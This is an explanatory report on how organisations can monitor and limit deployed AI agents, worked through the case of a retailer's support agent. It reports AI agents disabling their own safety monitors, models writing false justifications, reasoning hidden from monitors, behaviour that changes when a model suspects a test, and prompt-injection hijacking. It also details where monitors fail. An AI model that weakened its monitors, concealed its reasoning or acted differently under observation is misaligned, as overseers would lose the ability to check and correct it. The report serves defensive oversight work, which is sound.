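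OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, according to Business Today. Other companies, including Anthropic and Google, have also reported incidents that arose in tests, so test environments are a sensible place for any organisation to look for gaps in monitoring.

The retailer might carefully monitor its live support agent but not the new version that a programmer is testing on a laptop with a copy of the real customer database. An employee in marketing might connect a third agent to the company's mail without telling anyone. To find such agents, the retailer can look for payments to model providers, connections to their servers, and accounts that read customer data at unusual hours. If it finds 20 agents and monitors 18, it covers 90%, but the other two may have access to most of the data.

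The share of harm prevented is the product of coverage, detection, timing and staff response. Suppose monitored agents commit 90% of the harmful actions, the monitor catches 90% of those, 70% of the alerts come early enough, and staff act correctly on 90% of the early alerts. The retailer then prevents about 51% of the harm (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9), counting each action equally. Catching 99% of the monitored agents' harmful actions would raise this only to about 56%, while getting 90% of the alerts in time would raise it to about 66%.

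### Keeping agents away from their own monitors

Monitoring coverage can also shrink after installation. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the monitoring of agents during ordinary coding work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. Whatever the reason, a supervised agent should not be able to control how it is monitored.

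The retailer's support agent probably can't edit its harness, but a coding agent that maintains the harness can. If asked to make replies faster, the coding agent might remove the call to the reviewing model because it adds three seconds. The retailer can prevent this by storing the monitor's settings where the coding agent's credentials don't work and requiring a person to approve any change to them. The logs should go to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let agents alter old ones.

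The retailer also needs an alarm for missing data. If the mail server sends 40 of the agent's emails in an hour and the monitor receives no sessions from that hour, the agent is working unsupervised. Comparing the two counts would reveal this, even if every email was correct.

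## Whether agents' reasoning stays readable, and who can read it

When the support agent picks the wrong Ann Lee, its actions look like any other lookup and email. But its chain of thought might include a line like "two customers have this name, so I'll use the first one", which would give a reviewer a reason to hold the email. The agents that broke into Hugging Face often wrote openly about attacking other systems. Trajectory review therefore works better if agents keep writing these things down and the reviewer can read them.

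### The case for preserving readable reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) argues that systems that "think" in human language give supervisors an unusual opportunity, because a monitor can read the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The paper says the method will probably miss some misconduct, as every other known method does, and recommends adding it to existing safeguards. It also warns that the opportunity may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

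The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The chain of thought contributes to this only if four premises hold:

1. Hard tasks require the model to write out its reasoning.
2. The written reasoning reflects what drives the model's actions.
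3. Training leaves that connection intact.
4. The supervisor can see the text.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, add that a monitor has to catch harmful behaviour better by reading an agent's reasoning than by reading its actions alone. Otherwise, supervisors would lose little if the reasoning text disappeared.

### How much a model can do without writing

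A language model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers, so a model with 100 layers can carry out at most about 100 steps in sequence before its next token. Long calculations have therefore needed written text, which lets the model record an intermediate result, read it back and continue. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the same model can carry out up to about 100,000 steps in sequence.

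Some designs reduce that need. A looped transformer sends the numbers through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation per token. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses this design, though OpenAI hasn't definitively confirmed it.

AISI measured how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before solved problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

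OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. This includes tasks where it must answer immediately with a number, so it can't work through the problem in its answer. OpenAI had no plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off, but even with reasoning on, Astra produces very short or empty chains of thought more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

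The premise is still reasonable for long, difficult work. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning that a task requires. But matching a ticket to a customer is much easier than a 40-minute maths problem, and the support agent could choose the wrong Ann Lee without writing anything about the choice. The chain of thought is therefore least dependable for catching small, quick mistakes, which are probably most of what goes wrong at a retailer.

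### Whether the text reflects the decision

A chain of thought can be clear and still leave out the real reason for an action. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

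These percentages may make the reasoning look worse than it is. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. The two models Anthropic tested are also old now. Davies and Bearman report that unfaithful reasoning still appears consistently in Anthropic's recent internal audits, but less in its more powerful models.

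In a benchmark cited in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors did worse when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when a condition shaped the steps leading to it. If the agent has to work through the refund policy to reach a decision, the policy will probably appear in its reasoning, but a customer's angry tone might change the decision without appearing there.

Astra behaved similarly in one of OpenAI's tests, which added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained a rationale that looked independent of the opinion. A reviewer at the retailer could also read a sensible argument for a refund and not learn that the agent had given in to pressure. The reviewer could still check the refund against the policy without knowing why the agent granted it.

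### Reading reasoning compared with reading actions

OpenAI's monitorability tests measure how much the text helps. In each test, an agent performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the agent did. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answer with a known result. The tests ask three kinds of question:

- whether a change that the researchers introduced, such as a hint, influenced the agent's answer
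- which steps the agent took, on tasks such as maths problems that have only a few valid solutions
- whether the agent's work has a property that the researchers can check separately, such as code that cheats to pass its tests

The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. It always sees the inputs. OpenAI scores it with a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

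g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because its false-positive rate is 100%, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Like AUC, the score doesn't depend on how rare misconduct is, so most alarms can be false even when the score is high.

On average, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that could see only actions, and longer chains of thought made misconduct easier to detect. This is the best evidence for preserving readable reasoning. But in the same tests, the advantage shrank with Astra.

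| What the monitor read | Result for Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

The system card calls this "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI attributes most of the decrease to shorter chains of thought that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. In two of the test settings, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was long. Some of the improvement in monitoring actions was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them, but some came from the monitor misjudging Sol's work.

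OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its findings about Astra avoiding monitors come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to do so. That is a fair caveat about deliberate evasion, but the results in the table come from tests without such instructions.

OpenAI decided to release Astra because the model also appeared to behave better. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misconduct, compared with 73 of Sol's. However, monitors with full access generally did worse on Astra, so this monitor may have missed more of Astra's misconduct. For that to explain the whole difference, it would have to catch Astra's misconduct less than half as often as Sol's. That would be a very large drop, but a smaller one could explain part of the apparent improvement.

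A later AISI test shows that reading an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's conduct in a simulated security scenario. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought. OpenAI gave neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots. A plausible explanation from the agent can also lead a reviewer to excuse an action it would otherwise have questioned, which is one reason Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer in Claude Code.

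A deployer could guard against this by running the reviewer twice, with and without the reasoning, and holding an action if either run flagged it. On AISI's records, this would have missed at most 19%, though it would have raised more false alarms.

How useful an agent's reasoning is also depends on what the reader needs to know. OpenAI says that actions alone would reveal many kinds of severe misconduct, but often can't show whether the agent made an honest mistake or acted deliberately. A developer needs to know which it was to decide whether to retrain or withdraw a model. The retailer mainly needs to stop the email to the wrong Ann Lee, whatever the agent's reason for sending it.

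### What training does to the connection

Developers can accidentally damage the connection between a model's reasoning and its actions. Davies and Bearman warn that if training penalises particular content in the chain of thought, a model may learn to omit that content while behaving as before. Many researchers therefore want developers to avoid grading the chain of thought directly. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra.

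Astra nevertheless became much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers test this by giving a model a problem along with an instruction about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' failure at such tasks as reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. Six months later, in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%.

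Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind found no more control in Gemini 4 Argon than in Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for length. It described Argon as harder to monitor than its past models but still considered Argon's reasoning legible and informative.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) found that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can solve more problems without written reasoning, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, as can training on text that other models generated. OpenAI concludes that its models will become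 harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

Both measures are indirect. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that, in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors. A model that can write in lowercase on request also has no evident reason to hide a customer lookup. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

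Cost also explains part of the decline. Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a more powerful model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. A developer serving millions of requests therefore has a strong commercial reason to choose the shorter reasoning, even if it values readability.

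AISI had anticipated some of this. In May 2026 it published *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight would change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI still considers monitoring useful, according to 凤凰网, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

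### What deployers can see

A retailer can't use reasoning it never receives, even if that reasoning is perfectly faithful. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they are in use, compares what the main providers expose.

| Where the model runs | What the deployer can read |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chain of thought, if the deployer chooses the display mode that returns it |
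| OpenAI | A summary of the reasoning |
| Google Vertex AI | The full reasoning in Google's console, but only a signed code through the programming interface |
| AWS Bedrock | Whatever the provider of the chosen model exposes |

These settings can differ between models and change quickly, so the retailer should check what its own model returns. With Google's models, a programmer could use the console to study why the agent chose the wrong customer, but an automated reviewer works through the programming interface and would have no reasoning to read.

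A summary may omit the sentence a reviewer needs. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites a study that tested how well readers could predict whether a model's answer was correct. How much summaries or full reasoning helped depended heavily on the reader's capability and whether it had seen the original question. The retailer therefore can't assume that a summary is nearly as good as the full text, or that either will help its reviewer.

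Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold the reasoning text. Davies and Bearman note that competitors could use it to train their own models, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. OpenAI partly compensates by monitoring Astra's tool use for outside customers. Its monitor has access to the reasoning of the retailer's agent, but the retailer can't check how well the monitor works.

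Open-weight models remove the access problem. If the retailer runs one on its own servers, it can save the full chain of thought and the activations, and no provider can later replace them with a summary. The model also stays the same until the retailer changes it, so tests of its reasoning stay valid longer.

But access doesn't make the reasoning faithful. DeepSeek R1 is an open-weight model, and it didn't mention the hint in 61% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer. Open-weight models can also be much easier to hijack, as Gray Swan found with Nemotron. A retailer that switched to one mainly to read its reasoning could get better records but more frequent failures.

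### What evidence would settle the question

Developers would need to publish the same measurements for every new model. Davies and Bearman propose five things to disclose:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the full reasoning and check the relevant details of the model's architecture
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow)
- how well the reasoning reflects the model's actual computation, with several tests because no single one detects every kind of failure
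- what share of harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses
- how much the monitor improves when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions

They rated OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as fully disclosing only the last of these and partly disclosing the other four. Even for that comparison, each company uses different tasks and measures, so nobody can use it to rank their models. Davies and Bearman deliberately don't prescribe particular tests, partly to make it harder for developers to optimise for them. That concern is reasonable, but without common tests buyers can't compare the results. An outside organisation could run one set of private tests on every developer's models, as Gray Swan does for prompt injection.

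Outsiders would also need enough access to reproduce the results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of them. It had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. If the monitor has to come from the same company as the agent, an evaluator can't test whether another company's model would have caught more.

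Fuller access is possible, as in a pilot assessment by METR where the participating developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms. Google DeepMind says it may provide raw reasoning when an evaluation requires it. Anthropic says it would generally try to share architectural details highly relevant to a risk assessment, though it worries about leaks.

The measurements would also have to include real work. Exame reports that OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts in one evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions. A model may reason differently when it recognises a test, so good test results might not carry over to a support desk.

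If outsiders ran the same tests on several generations of models and found that reading the reasoning still helped monitors about as much as before, deployers could reasonably rely on it as additional evidence. If the benefit kept shrinking, they would have to rely on monitoring actions or reading the model's internal states. Publishing the results wouldn't stop the decline, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline and released the model anyway. OpenAI has said it won't accept further losses beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. Outsiders could hold it to that only if they knew the limit and could measure the losses themselves.

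## How to decide which controls to rely on

The retailer has to choose its support agent's permissions now, before anyone has established how reliably monitors work in deployment or how long agents' reasoning will stay readable. It can still work out how much damage the agent could do, which determines how good the controls have to be.

### What the agent could complete before anyone else decides

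The maximum completed effect is the worst an agent can do before anyone else makes a decision. OpenAI's enterprise guide adds two more measures. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place.

Suppose the retailer has 200,000 customers, and the agent can look up any of them and email any address. Its reachable surface is all 200,000 records and every mailbox. If the database returns at most 50 records an hour and nobody checks on the agent for ten hours overnight, the effective blast radius is 500 records. The maximum completed effect is all 500 records emailed to a stranger, because no step requires approval. A rule that holds emails to unfamiliar addresses would reduce both figures, while an alert that nobody reads until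 morning would not change either.

The number of records doesn't show how serious a leak would be or whether the retailer could repair it. The table applies two of Partnership on AI's criteria, stakes and reversibility, to the support agent. It also covers refunds and address changes, two permissions the retailer is considering adding.

| Action | What is at stake | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
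| Read a customer's record | Personal data | Not once the agent has disclosed it |
| Send a reply | Personal data, and promises that may bind the retailer | No |
| Issue a refund | Money | Only if the customer or the bank cooperates |
| Change a customer's address | Parcels, and perhaps control of the account | A backup restores the address but not a parcel already sent to the wrong one |
| Add a note to a ticket | Little | Yes |

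Partnership on AI's third criterion, what the agent's design makes possible, is the easiest to change. The support agent doesn't need to pick its own tools or remember earlier tickets.

OpenAI also asks which harmful outcomes would be hard to detect afterwards. For the retailer, that outcome is the single email sent to the wrong Ann Lee. Nobody would find it in the logs, so the retailer has to prevent it or accept that it will sometimes happen.

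### Six questions to ask about a control

Once the retailer knows which outcomes it has to prevent, it can ask the same questions about every control that might prevent them.

1. What information does it get? A reviewer that never learns who signed in can't notice that the agent picked the wrong Ann Lee, however capable it is.
2. Does it block the action or only report it? Following one faulty email through the system shows the last moment at which something could still have stopped it.
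3. Who measured it, against whom, and at what false-alarm rate? A test on old injections says little about attackers who adapt, or about honest mistakes.
4. Can the agent alter it? This includes the control's settings and logs, and any list of actions that need approval.
5. What happens when it fails? The agent may stop, or it may carry on without supervision.
6. Does it survive a change of model? A mail rule does, but an activation probe has to be rebuilt.

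Buyers who ask vendors about measurement will often get a poor answer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops that NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring tools. One asked about the commercial products, "Has anyone assessed them?" A retailer can at least ask the vendor for raw counts and use the false-positive rate to estimate how many false alarms its own tickets would trigger each day.

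Whether an agent can tamper with a control depends on more than file permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to run where they can't write to logs, and want a person to review any request to delete audit records. They also say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, three US agencies advise developers to treat a monitored model's output as something that might contain an attack on the monitor that reads it.

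The simplest way to find out what happens when a control fails is to switch it off. A programmer can disconnect the reviewer on a copy of the system with invented customers, then submit a ticket. If the reply goes out anyway, the reviewer protects customers only while it is running, and the retailer needs an alarm that goes off when it stops.

Tools change over time, as models do. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector, and recommends keeping new actions disabled until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

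For the main types of control, the evidence so far supports these roles:

| Control | Available to deployers? | Best evidence | Main failure | Suitable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials and fixed rules on tools | Yes, with some building | The deployer can test each rule itself | Wrong rules, and harm within the rules | Main limit on damage |
| Sandbox and network limits | Yes | Wide use, though agents have escaped from sandboxes | Harm through permitted tools | Closing routes around the fixed rules |
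| Endpoint detection and response | Yes | Near-perfect detection in MITRE's 2025 tests, which vendors could prepare for | Harmful use of permitted actions | Catching malware and intruders on the agent's machine |
| Human approval | Yes | Paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands | Approval by habit | A few rare actions that are easy to judge |
| Injection guardrail | Yes | Two filters cut attacks on Mythos 5 in a browser from 29.7% to 0%, by Anthropic's figures | New wording, and harmless text that looks like an attack | Reducing the number of hijackings and warning of attempts |
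| Trajectory review | In some coding products; otherwise the deployer builds it | Anthropic's reviewer caught 83% of 52 real cases of overreach | Misjudging what the user authorised | A second check on replies, and a way to find recurring mistakes |
| Separating plans from untrusted data, as in CaMeL | Mostly research code | 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded in an outside test | Many unfinished tasks | Trials with predictable workflows |
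| Reading the chain of thought | Depends on the provider | It helped monitors in OpenAI's tests, but less with GPT-6 Astra | Short or incomplete reasoning | Extra evidence for an investigation |
| Activation probes | Only with an open-weight model | No published detection rates for agents' misconduct | Unfamiliar misconduct, and any change of model | A first screen for developers |

The most readily available controls in this table aren't necessarily the best tested. Anyone can buy a guardrail, but it may not perform like the pair of filters in Anthropic's test. Fixed rules have almost no published test results, but a retailer can check its own in an afternoon by trying to break them.

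### A test for relying on a control

Official guidance recommends several layers of control but doesn't specify how much a deployer can rely on each one. One possible rule is to rely on a control only if harm stays tolerable when every less proven control fails to detect the problem. No agency or standards body has adopted this rule, which is deliberately stricter than adding up the layers' detection rates.

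The retailer divides its controls into proven and unproven. It might count a fixed rule as proven if the rule runs outside the model, the agent can't alter it, and staff have tried to get past it since the last change. For a probabilistic control, the retailer might require an independent test on cases that are new to the control but resemble the retailer's own. Even then, it should assume the control will miss as often as it did in that test.

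The retailer then assumes that every unproven control misses. If H is the worst harm that could still happen before somebody noticed, and T is the most harm the retailer is willing to tolerate, the permissions pass the test when

H ≤ T

If H is larger, the retailer has to narrow the permissions or get better evidence for one of the unproven controls. Buying another unproven monitor doesn't lower H, because the calculation assumes that unproven monitors catch nothing. The retailer also has to decide which controls are proven before it calculates H. Otherwise, it could pass by counting as proven whichever monitor brought H down far enough.

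Refunds show the difference between the worst loss and the average loss. Suppose the payment system lets the agent refund up to $50 at a time and $1,000 a day, and finance staff check the refunds each morning. The worst loss before anyone notices is $1,000. A vendor then offers a reviewing model that catches 90% of wrongful refunds, which would cut that loss to $100 on average. Raising the daily limit to $10,000 would still raise the worst loss to $10,000, because the model could miss every wrongful refund. The average loss would be $1,000 on a day when the agent wrongly refunded the full limit.

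But the average assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If both misread the refund policy in the same way, the reviewer will approve every wrongful refund and the retailer will lose $10,000. Under the reliance test, the retailer can install the reviewer to lower its average loss, but the limit stays at $1,000.

The test's weakest point is that it leaves the choice of T to the deployer. The retailer would lose money on a wrongful refund, but its customers would suffer most of the harm from a leak, and nobody asks them what they would tolerate. A named manager should set T in writing before the project team starts arguing for wider permissions. The OpenAI guide also recommends that every agent have an accountable owner.

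Proven controls can fail too, so the retailer can repeat the calculation with each fixed rule switched off in turn to find out which ones matter most. Without the mail rule, a hijacked agent could send one customer's record to a stranger. If the database limit failed instead, the agent could read everyone's records and email them to an attacker who is also a customer. The mail rule would allow that email because the attacker's address is on file. The database limit therefore deserves more frequent testing.

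### The support agent's permissions and monitors

The retailer decides that it can tolerate exposing one customer's order history in an incident or losing $1,000 in refunds in a day, but not leaking many customers' identifiable records. The agent's original design fails this test because it let the agent search all customers and write to anyone. The following permissions come much closer to meeting these limits.

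| Part of the job | What the agent may do | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Use its own account, with a new short-lived token for each ticket | The token service |
| Customer data | Read the orders, charges and delivery status of the customer who signed in to write the ticket, but not her name, address or card number | The database, on every request |
| Email | Write the text of a reply, which the mail tool sends to the address on file; any other recipient needs a person's approval | A policy check that holds the mail credential |
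| Refunds | Refund a confirmed duplicate charge of up to $50 to the original card, within a daily total of $1,000 | The payment system |
| Refund tickets | Draft replies to tickets that customers file under "refunds", for a person to approve | The ticketing system |
| Account details | Nothing | The agent has no tool for changing them |
| Attachments and commands | Nothing; employees open attachments | A sandbox without a command line |
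| Network | Reach the model provider and the retailer's own gateways | The firewall |
| Memory | Keep nothing from one ticket to the next | The harness |

If a customer hasn't signed in, the agent can answer only general questions. This is inconvenient for people who have forgotten their passwords, and employees will have to help some of them. But the agent no longer has to guess who a customer is, which is how it sent an order history to the wrong Ann Lee.

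The retailer then adds monitors:

- A separate log store, which the agent can't alter, records who started each task, the tool and destination of each action, any approval, and the result. This is close to OpenAI's suggested minimum, which also calls for limiting the sensitive content in the logs.
- A program suspends the agent's email access if the mail server's count of sent emails doesn't match the sessions in the log.
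- EDR runs on the server.
- An injection guardrail scans each ticket. If it flags one, the agent answers without access to the database.
- A model from another developer reads each draft with the ticket, the order data and the refund policy, and can hold the draft for a person.
- An employee reads 20 randomly chosen sessions a day, and a manager occasionally plants a faulty draft to see who catches it.

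Suppose the guardrail, the reviewing model and the employee all miss the misuse. The stranger with the broken kettle hijacks the agent, but he hasn't signed in, so the agent has no records to send him. If he signs in first, he can get only his own orders. Someone with a customer's stolen password can get her order history, but he could already see that on the website. An employee who wants a former partner's address can't get it from the agent, because the agent doesn't receive addresses.

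A compromised component is harder to contain. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that sorts support tickets and uses a third-party scheduling component. The organisation grants the component broad access at start-up and never checks it again. An attacker who takes over the component can use the account tools and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

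The retailer's database checks a new token for each ticket, so the same attacker couldn't search all customers' records. But by waiting for tickets to arrive, at 42 an hour, he could collect about 420 order histories in ten hours. The histories wouldn't include names or addresses, although some customers will have written theirs in the ticket. The retailer can reduce this risk by not using third-party components, but it still relies on EDR to notice an intruder on the server, as it does for its other systems. EDR has been tested for that job, but mostly with settings that vendors had prepared. Relying on it is the weakest part of the design, and the retailer should pay someone to attack the server while EDR runs with its everyday settings before it counts EDR as proven.

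The agent can still promise a refund in a reply to an ordinary ticket. No fixed rule can reliably recognise a promise, so the retailer has to be willing to honour the occasional mistaken one. To make these mistakes rarer, it has people approve replies to refund tickets. If there are 50 such tickets a day and each takes 30 seconds, the approvals take 25 minutes a day.

The retailer shouldn't switch on all of these permissions on the first day, because the six agencies recommend starting with limited access and expanding it as the evidence allows. For the first month, the agent could write drafts that employees send, while the guardrail and the reviewing model only record their verdicts. At 1,000 tickets a day, that would give the retailer 30,000 verdicts to compare with its employees' decisions. The retailer could also use that month to run the response drills OpenAI recommends, which include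 an attempted transfer of sensitive data. Staff would practise both stopping the agent and cancelling its tokens.

### What official guidance and law require

The six agencies' joint guidance is stricter than the reliance test. A retailer that followed the advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks would let the agent answer general questions but leave order histories, which are personal data, to employees.

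The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that tools and standards are immature, and that current methods for evaluating agents can miss so much that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible. Until that changes, they advise organisations to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

The same agencies recommend monitoring prompts, tool calls, memory, decisions and internal reasoning, which many deployers can't get from their model provider. They don't set a minimum detection rate, so a retailer whose reviewing model caught one bad reply in ten could meet the recommendation as fully as one whose model caught nine.

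Most US guidance specific to agents is unfinished. In February 2026, NIST was still asking which standards existed for managing agents' identities and access, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST followed it with ten principles in October. Because of a September 2026 executive order, US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", so their newer documents have unfamiliar titles.

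Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes principles that would give each agent its own identity, temporary and minimal access, and a record it cannot alter. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, as the retailer's policy check is meant to do. NIST states that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and acknowledges that today's technology doesn't fully meet every principle.

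NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project is adapting the institute's general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. In late October, overlays for single agents and groups of agents were still only proposed, with no drafts. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its advice on logging and incident response. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary for attacks on agents, which is open for comment until 18 December.

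The most detailed US document on supervision is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. The agencies advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes, and to test controls before relying on them. According to National Law Review's summary, the monitoring practices cover the model, the harness, the machine and the network. After an incident, the agencies advise organisations to confirm that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent, and to check that the improved controls would have caught the incident.

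A deployer that adopts these practices should note that the agencies' definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection. The definition covers significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's limits, and the agencies treat an injected action as instructed. If the kettle ticket hijacked the support agent, that would not count as a control incident, even though customers would suffer the same leak. The retailer needs its own incident rules to cover both injected and uninstructed actions.

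Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave organisations attacked by rogue agents dangerously exposed. He writes from the security industry, which sells products to those organisations, but the practices are indeed mainly for the people running the agents. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review still expect courts and insurers to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If they are right, the practices could influence what a court expects of a retailer, even though they are voluntary and written for AI developers.

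The EU AI Act is binding, but its main logging and oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

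An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that answers questions about orders would normally fall outside both groups, but the retailer would be covered if it used an agent to choose between job applicants. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and their providers to declare that level, but the Act sets no minimum recall for the monitors of those systems.

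In October 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency opened a consultation on a draft addendum about agents to its voluntary guidelines on securing AI systems. The draft recommends that organisations map an agent's workflow and choose controls according to the risks they find, which is similar to the procedure for the support agent.

Regulators have a good reason not to set a single detection rate. Rao and colleagues found that monitoring depends heavily on the use, and a rate that suits a support agent might be dangerously low for one that controls a power station. Regulators could still require vendors to publish recall and false-positive rates and say where the test material came from. Currently, a deployer can comply with a monitoring duty without knowing whether its monitor works.

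### Whether waiting for proof leaves agents unwatched

Critics of a strict test can point out that organisations already run agents. Independent evidence about monitors may take years, and a company that waits for it would have nothing watching its agents in the meantime. OpenAI's unmonitored evaluation in July supports the critics, because even a mediocre monitor might have raised an alarm.

The reliance test restricts what the agent may do, not how closely the retailer may watch it. The retailer can therefore install an unproven reviewer today and let it hold suspicious drafts, but can't use it as a reason to give the agent access to the whole customer database. Running the reviewer is also the quickest way to get the missing evidence, since nobody else can measure its false alarms on the retailer's own tickets.

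A better objection is that tight permissions may push employees toward tools their employer can't monitor. Participants in NIST's workshops said that employees sometimes use personal accounts even when they have approved AI tools. If the support agent can't do enough, someone may paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot at home. The retailer should look for this and treat it as a serious drawback of the limits. OpenAI suggests granting temporary extra access when a legitimate task needs it, which at least keeps the work within the supervised system.

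The retailer can also widen the agent's permissions as evidence accumulates. Suppose independent testers plant 400 faulty refund replies and the reviewing model stops 360 of them, a miss rate of 10%. If the agent makes one mistaken promise a day, the retailer would have to honour about one every ten days, which it may prefer to spending 25 minutes a day on approvals. It could then let the agent answer some refund tickets without human approval. It should still cap the number of these tickets, in case the agent and the reviewer misread the refund policy in the same way. It should also repeat the test when either model changes.
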